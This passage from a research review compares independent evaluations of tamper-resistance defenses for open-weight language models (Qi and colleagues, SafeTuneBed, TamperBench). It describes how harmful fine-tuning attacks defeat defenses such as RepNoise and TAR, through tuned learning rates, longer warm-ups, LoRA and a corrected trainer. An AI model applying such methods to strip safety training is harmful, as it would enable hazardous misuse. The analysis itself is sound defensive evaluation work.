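Nearly every ranking so far comes from a team that included its own defense. Two groups have tested existing defenses without promoting a new one. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) is a toolkit for running many defenses under the same conditions. A larger team with the same first author later turned it into a benchmark, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

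| | Qi and colleagues | SafeTuneBed | TamperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Princeton, Google | Waterloo, Toronto | Waterloo, FAR.AI and others |
| Defended models | the inventors' released weights | trained by the evaluators | 5 released by inventors, 21 trained by the evaluators |
| Contact with the inventors | yes, to check the reimplementation | none reported | inventors of two defenses are co-authors |
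| Settings of the defenses | as released | one fixed value each | mostly the papers' defaults, with a search for two |
| Settings of the attacks | the original ones, then small changes | taken from earlier papers | 40 trials for almost every attack and model |
| Repeats | usually five seeds | three seeds | no separate seeds reported |

### RepNoise and TAR under slightly different attacks

Qi and colleagues attacked the released RepNoise model with the original code, data, hyperparameters and classifier, and reproduced the published scores. They then shuffled the attacker's examples, which the original code always presented in the same order, and changed nothing else. The published scores lay within the range of their five shuffled runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the model in the worst run became almost as harmful as the undefended model did under the same attack.

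RepNoise's result is therefore reproducible in the narrow sense but not robust. All five runs started from the same defended weights, so the spread between them comes from the attack alone. The original attack code had no randomness, so if Rosati and colleagues used it for their three seeds, the differences they found came from training the defense, and RepNoise would be unstable during both defense training and the attack.

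The second change was to the trainer, the program that feeds examples to the model and updates its weights. Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise team's trainer with a widely used one from Hugging Face and kept everything else the same. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the model defended with RepNoise ended up as harmful as the undefended model.

They also found an error in the original attack code, which computed the loss on every token, including the prompt and the padding. Padding is filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long, so the attacker was partly training the model to predict filler. This probably weakened the attack, although Qi and colleagues list other differences between the trainers. The error also makes RepNoise's published scores harder to use as a check on new code, because a team with a correct trainer could miss the expected 0.08 even if it reimplemented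 the defense faithfully.

Qi and colleagues found a similar result for TAR when they reran three of the original attacks with five seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and one restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. Those values were again within the range of the reruns, but the most successful run of each attack restored accuracy to over 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

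One of the three attacks, which raised the learning rate gradually over 30 steps and then kept it constant, sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues lengthened this warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decline afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently. Their training curves show that, under the original settings, the first few updates to the TAR model are very large and the loss jumps. This probably damages the model that the attacker is trying to train, and a more gradual warm-up avoids the damage.

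Tamirisa and colleagues had encountered this problem while developing TAR. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss directly, the loss spiked for a few steps and then stayed low. They switched to an objective that rewards uncertainty in the model's predictions, and this hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack in their training runs. The later curves indicate that the finished model's resistance still depended partly on an early spike in the attacker's loss.

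Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR results were averaged. Of the 28 attacks in the version they examined, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on one biology dataset and only two used LoRA, which both teams found largely defeats TAR. As a hypothetical example, if two attacks restored accuracy to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 27.5%, and the defense would look almost perfect even though an attacker needs only one method that works.

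### TAR's second version

The test format also affected the results. The standard test for hazardous knowledge presents multiple-choice questions without chat formatting and reads the answer from the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on this test, which is no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or people identify the chosen letter in its written answers. The model then scored above 45%, before any attack.

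After Qi and colleagues had tested this model, Tamirisa and colleagues released a second one. They explained that the retain set, the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, had contained many biology-related examples. They had removed these and retrained the model. At their request, Qi and colleagues used the second version for their main results, including the attacks described above. It no longer gave better answers in the chat format, but it had serious side effects, as had the first version:

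| Test | No defense | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval), % correct | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers on HEX-PHI, % | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers about harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

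Perplexity here measures how improbable the text is under another model, GPT-2, and a high value usually means the text is garbled. Cleaning the retain set suppressed more of the model's biology knowledge, including answers to questions such as what microbiology is. Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, on which TAR loses about ten points, so their evaluation missed the near-total loss of mathematical ability. Both versions also complied with more harmful requests than the original model.

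Neither RepNoise nor TAR seems to have removed the information it was meant to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored most of its tendency to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning the TAR model on TAR's own retain set restored most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Since the fine-tuning data contained none of the suppressed material, the models must have kept it.

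The claims for TAR have narrowed. Qi and colleagues quote a version of the TAR paper that claims resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In a revised version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps and up to 26 attacks, and give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. Qi and colleagues ran attacks of 1,000 steps, which is well within the earlier claim but twice the 500-step example. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and SEAM, a defense with a self-destructive loss term, are both vulnerable, though TAR is less so.

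These results all concern attackers who have the model's weights. Qi and colleagues did not test the milder attack through a fine-tuning service, and they did not run Vaccine, Lisa or Booster. Their results cast doubt on the original claims for RepNoise and TAR but do not show how either defense ranks in the shared setup.

### SafeTuneBed: one interface for many defenses

Qi and colleagues published their code, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes it as focused on their paper's results and hard to extend. SafeTuneBed was a more general attempt. The SafeTuneBed paper reports that, of 24 defenses from a single year, over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense paper used.

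The toolkit keeps separate lists of datasets, defenses and metrics. A dataset entry sets the task and the share of harmful examples. Each defense has its own training function, with stored settings for each dataset. A user picks one entry from each list, and the program mixes the data, trains the model and scores it. Switching the defense from Lisa to Vaccine leaves the data and the metrics unchanged.

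The design can accommodate defenses at every stage, but the reported experiments are a small demonstration. Hossain and colleagues compare plain LoRA fine-tuning with Lisa and Vaccine on seven tasks. They also name SafeLoRA, which repairs the adapter after the user's training, but discuss no results for it.

SafeTuneBed supplies code and a new experiment instead of reproducing a published table. It started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which is already safety-trained, and tested harmful ratios of 0, 0.05 and 0.3 with prompts from outside BeaverTails. On SST2 it used 5,000 examples for 20 epochs in batches of five, which makes 20,000 updates, ten times as many as in the Booster paper's default attack. Because the setup differs, SafeTuneBed's scores can't confirm or refute the older ones.

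Lisa was the safest method under heavy attack. With the instruction dataset Alpaca and 30% harmful data, its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.01, compared with 3.28 for Vaccine and 3.53 for plain fine-tuning. The Booster and BECON papers also report that Lisa is safer than Vaccine under attack. On harmless data, however, Lisa was sometimes the least safe of the three.

The settings make this agreement less convincing. Hossain and colleagues ran Vaccine at ρ = 0.1 and Lisa at ρ = 1. The inventors of both methods searched for good values in the Booster paper and settled on 5 for Vaccine and 0.01 for Lisa. If the two codebases scale ρ in the same way, SafeTuneBed used one fiftieth of the perturbation for Vaccine and a hundred times the penalty for Lisa. That would make Vaccine behave more like plain fine-tuning and keep the Lisa model closer to its safe starting point. Hossain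 and colleagues report no search for either value, and averaging over three seeds doesn't correct for a poorly chosen value.

One of their safety metrics is also crude. It counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase from a list of refusals, which includes the words "illegal" and "unethical". An answer containing "illegal" therefore counts as safe, whereas the same word raised an answer's harmfulness in the keyword score that Akram and colleagues used.

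### TamperBench: searching for the strongest attack

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues write that research on tamper resistance is in "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Their main evidence is a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses resist only several hundred.

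The benchmark tunes hyperparameters for the attack, whereas earlier papers tuned them for the new defense. For almost every combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues try 40 configurations, varying the learning rate, number of steps, prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. They discard any configuration that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. From the rest, they keep the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

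One re-evaluation applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses, using weights released by the defenses' developers. Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama model reached 0.88 in the worst case, and the version with CRL, a defense that separates the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests, reached 0.87. The worst case for the version with TAR was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

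TAR's apparent advantage has two weaknesses. The first is its loss of ability, which Hossain and colleagues liken to a drop in MMLU scores that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. The second is a possible mismatch between the model and the test. Tamirisa and colleagues used MMLU for the models they trained to suppress hazardous knowledge, and a different test for those they trained to refuse. If the released weights belong to a model of the first kind, TamperBench tested it on refusals it was not trained to preserve.

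The limit on lost ability also affects TAR differently. Hossain and colleagues use 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The undefended model answers about 252 correctly, and the limit allows an attack to lower its score by 25 answers. TAR answers about 101 correctly, so the limit allows a drop of only ten, which is close to the standard error of nine for a score this low. The filter may therefore discard some effective attacks on TAR because of chance or a small further loss of ability.

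In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues trained seven defenses themselves on each of three models with eight billion parameters. Their results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Defense | Average score after malicious attacks | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | |
| TAR | 0.79 | no effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | within 0.04 of no defense | the same on Qwen3-8B |
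| CTRL, Targeted Vaccine | at least 0.70 | MMLU-Pro falls to 0.07–0.09 |

The scores in the last row are the lowest, but they are of little use for ranking because MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and those two models did no better than guessing. TAR comes next, and the four defenses in the second-to-last row are practically tied with no defense.

Some of the benchmark's authors had a stake in these results. They include inventors of CRL and LAT, two of the five released defenses, neither of which did well. They also include a developer of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful answers together with a jailbreak prompt. They report that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe attack, but its strongest variant averaged 0.84 across models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all weights, so this finding hardly affects the conclusions about the defenses.

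### How well the ports work

Hossain and colleagues describe how they checked each of the seven implementations before relying on it.

| Defense | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT 0.03, compared with 0.18 undefended |
| Targeted Vaccine | published test with 10% harmful data | 7% harmful answers, compared with 14.97% published |
| TAR | five attacks from the original paper | average 0.717, compared with 0.760 undefended |
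| CTRL | LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.37, compared with 0.58 undefended |
| CRL | automated search for jailbreak prompts | 5% success, compared with 15% undefended |
| SDD | published table | similar effect, different numbers |
| RSN-Tune | fine-tuning on harmless data | no benefit found |

The checks on Targeted Vaccine and SDD are anchor runs because they compare the port with a published result. Most of the others show only that the defense has some effect. The RSN-Tune check failed, but the original code showed no benefit either, so the port alone is unlikely to be the cause.

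Hossain and colleagues changed two of the papers' default settings, although their main text describes the settings as defaults. They trained CTRL for five epochs instead of 50 because the longer training made the model forget too much. For SDD, they used 40 times the published learning rate because the published value had little effect. The changes seem reasonable, and both defenses still failed.

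TamperBench includes two different methods that have both been called TAR. The original, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates an attacker who takes 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer. The version in the code for Targeted Vaccine, which TamperBench calls TAR-V, simulates one step with a simpler optimizer. This changes the defense's training objective, so TAR results produced with that code are weak evidence about the original method.

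Hossain and colleagues then tuned the Booster and TAR-V defenses as well, running 30 trials for each against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR-V reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

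This supports the suspicion that baselines look worse when they aren't tuned. It also helps reconcile the Booster paper's results with TamperBench's, because Booster can work well against a limited attack and still fail against an attacker who has the weights and searches for good settings. Tuning against the full attack might have helped more, but Hossain and colleagues did not try it.

### The case for a common benchmark

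Huang and colleagues say in their survey that a standard benchmark is imperative, and the history of RepNoise and TAR supports this. RepNoise looked stronger than it was because the attack trainer was flawed, and TAR did because the attacks it was tested on were too similar to each other. With a shared toolkit, many people can inspect the same trainer, and fixing an error in it improves every later comparison. Teams also avoid repeating the work of a careful port, since one check of TAR against its original paper can serve all of them.

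A benchmark can also have the same problems as the shared setup. TamperBench searches over many learning rates but draws its harmful training data from a single collection, and most of its results concern models of up to eight billion parameters. If it becomes the standard, researchers will develop defenses against its attacks and data, and good scores will become weaker evidence that a defense works against others. Adding new attacks regularly would help, though scores from different versions would then no longer be comparable.

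The maintainers' own implementations are a more serious risk. As with the shared setup, one mistake in a popular toolkit would carry over into every paper that uses it. SafeTuneBed's values of ρ could have spread this way. TamperBench's checks reduce the risk, but they would not catch a port that works at half its proper strength.

There is also no single benchmark to adopt yet. *TamperTest*, a framework presented in 2026, measures safety throughout the attacker's training instead of only before and after it, and summarizes the result in its own metric. A defense that delays the damage could score well on TamperTest but fail on TamperBench, which keeps only the most harmful result.

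Developers could avoid most disputes over reimplementations of their defenses by submitting their own defended weights, as TamperBench allows, so that evaluators control only the attack. This works for alignment-stage defenses such as Vaccine, Booster and TAR. Fine-tuning-stage defenses such as Lisa and SafeInstr have no defended weights to submit, so someone has to run the method itself. TamperBench excludes these defenses because an attacker who holds the weights would not use them. Its results therefore can't show whether a provider should choose Lisa or Booster.
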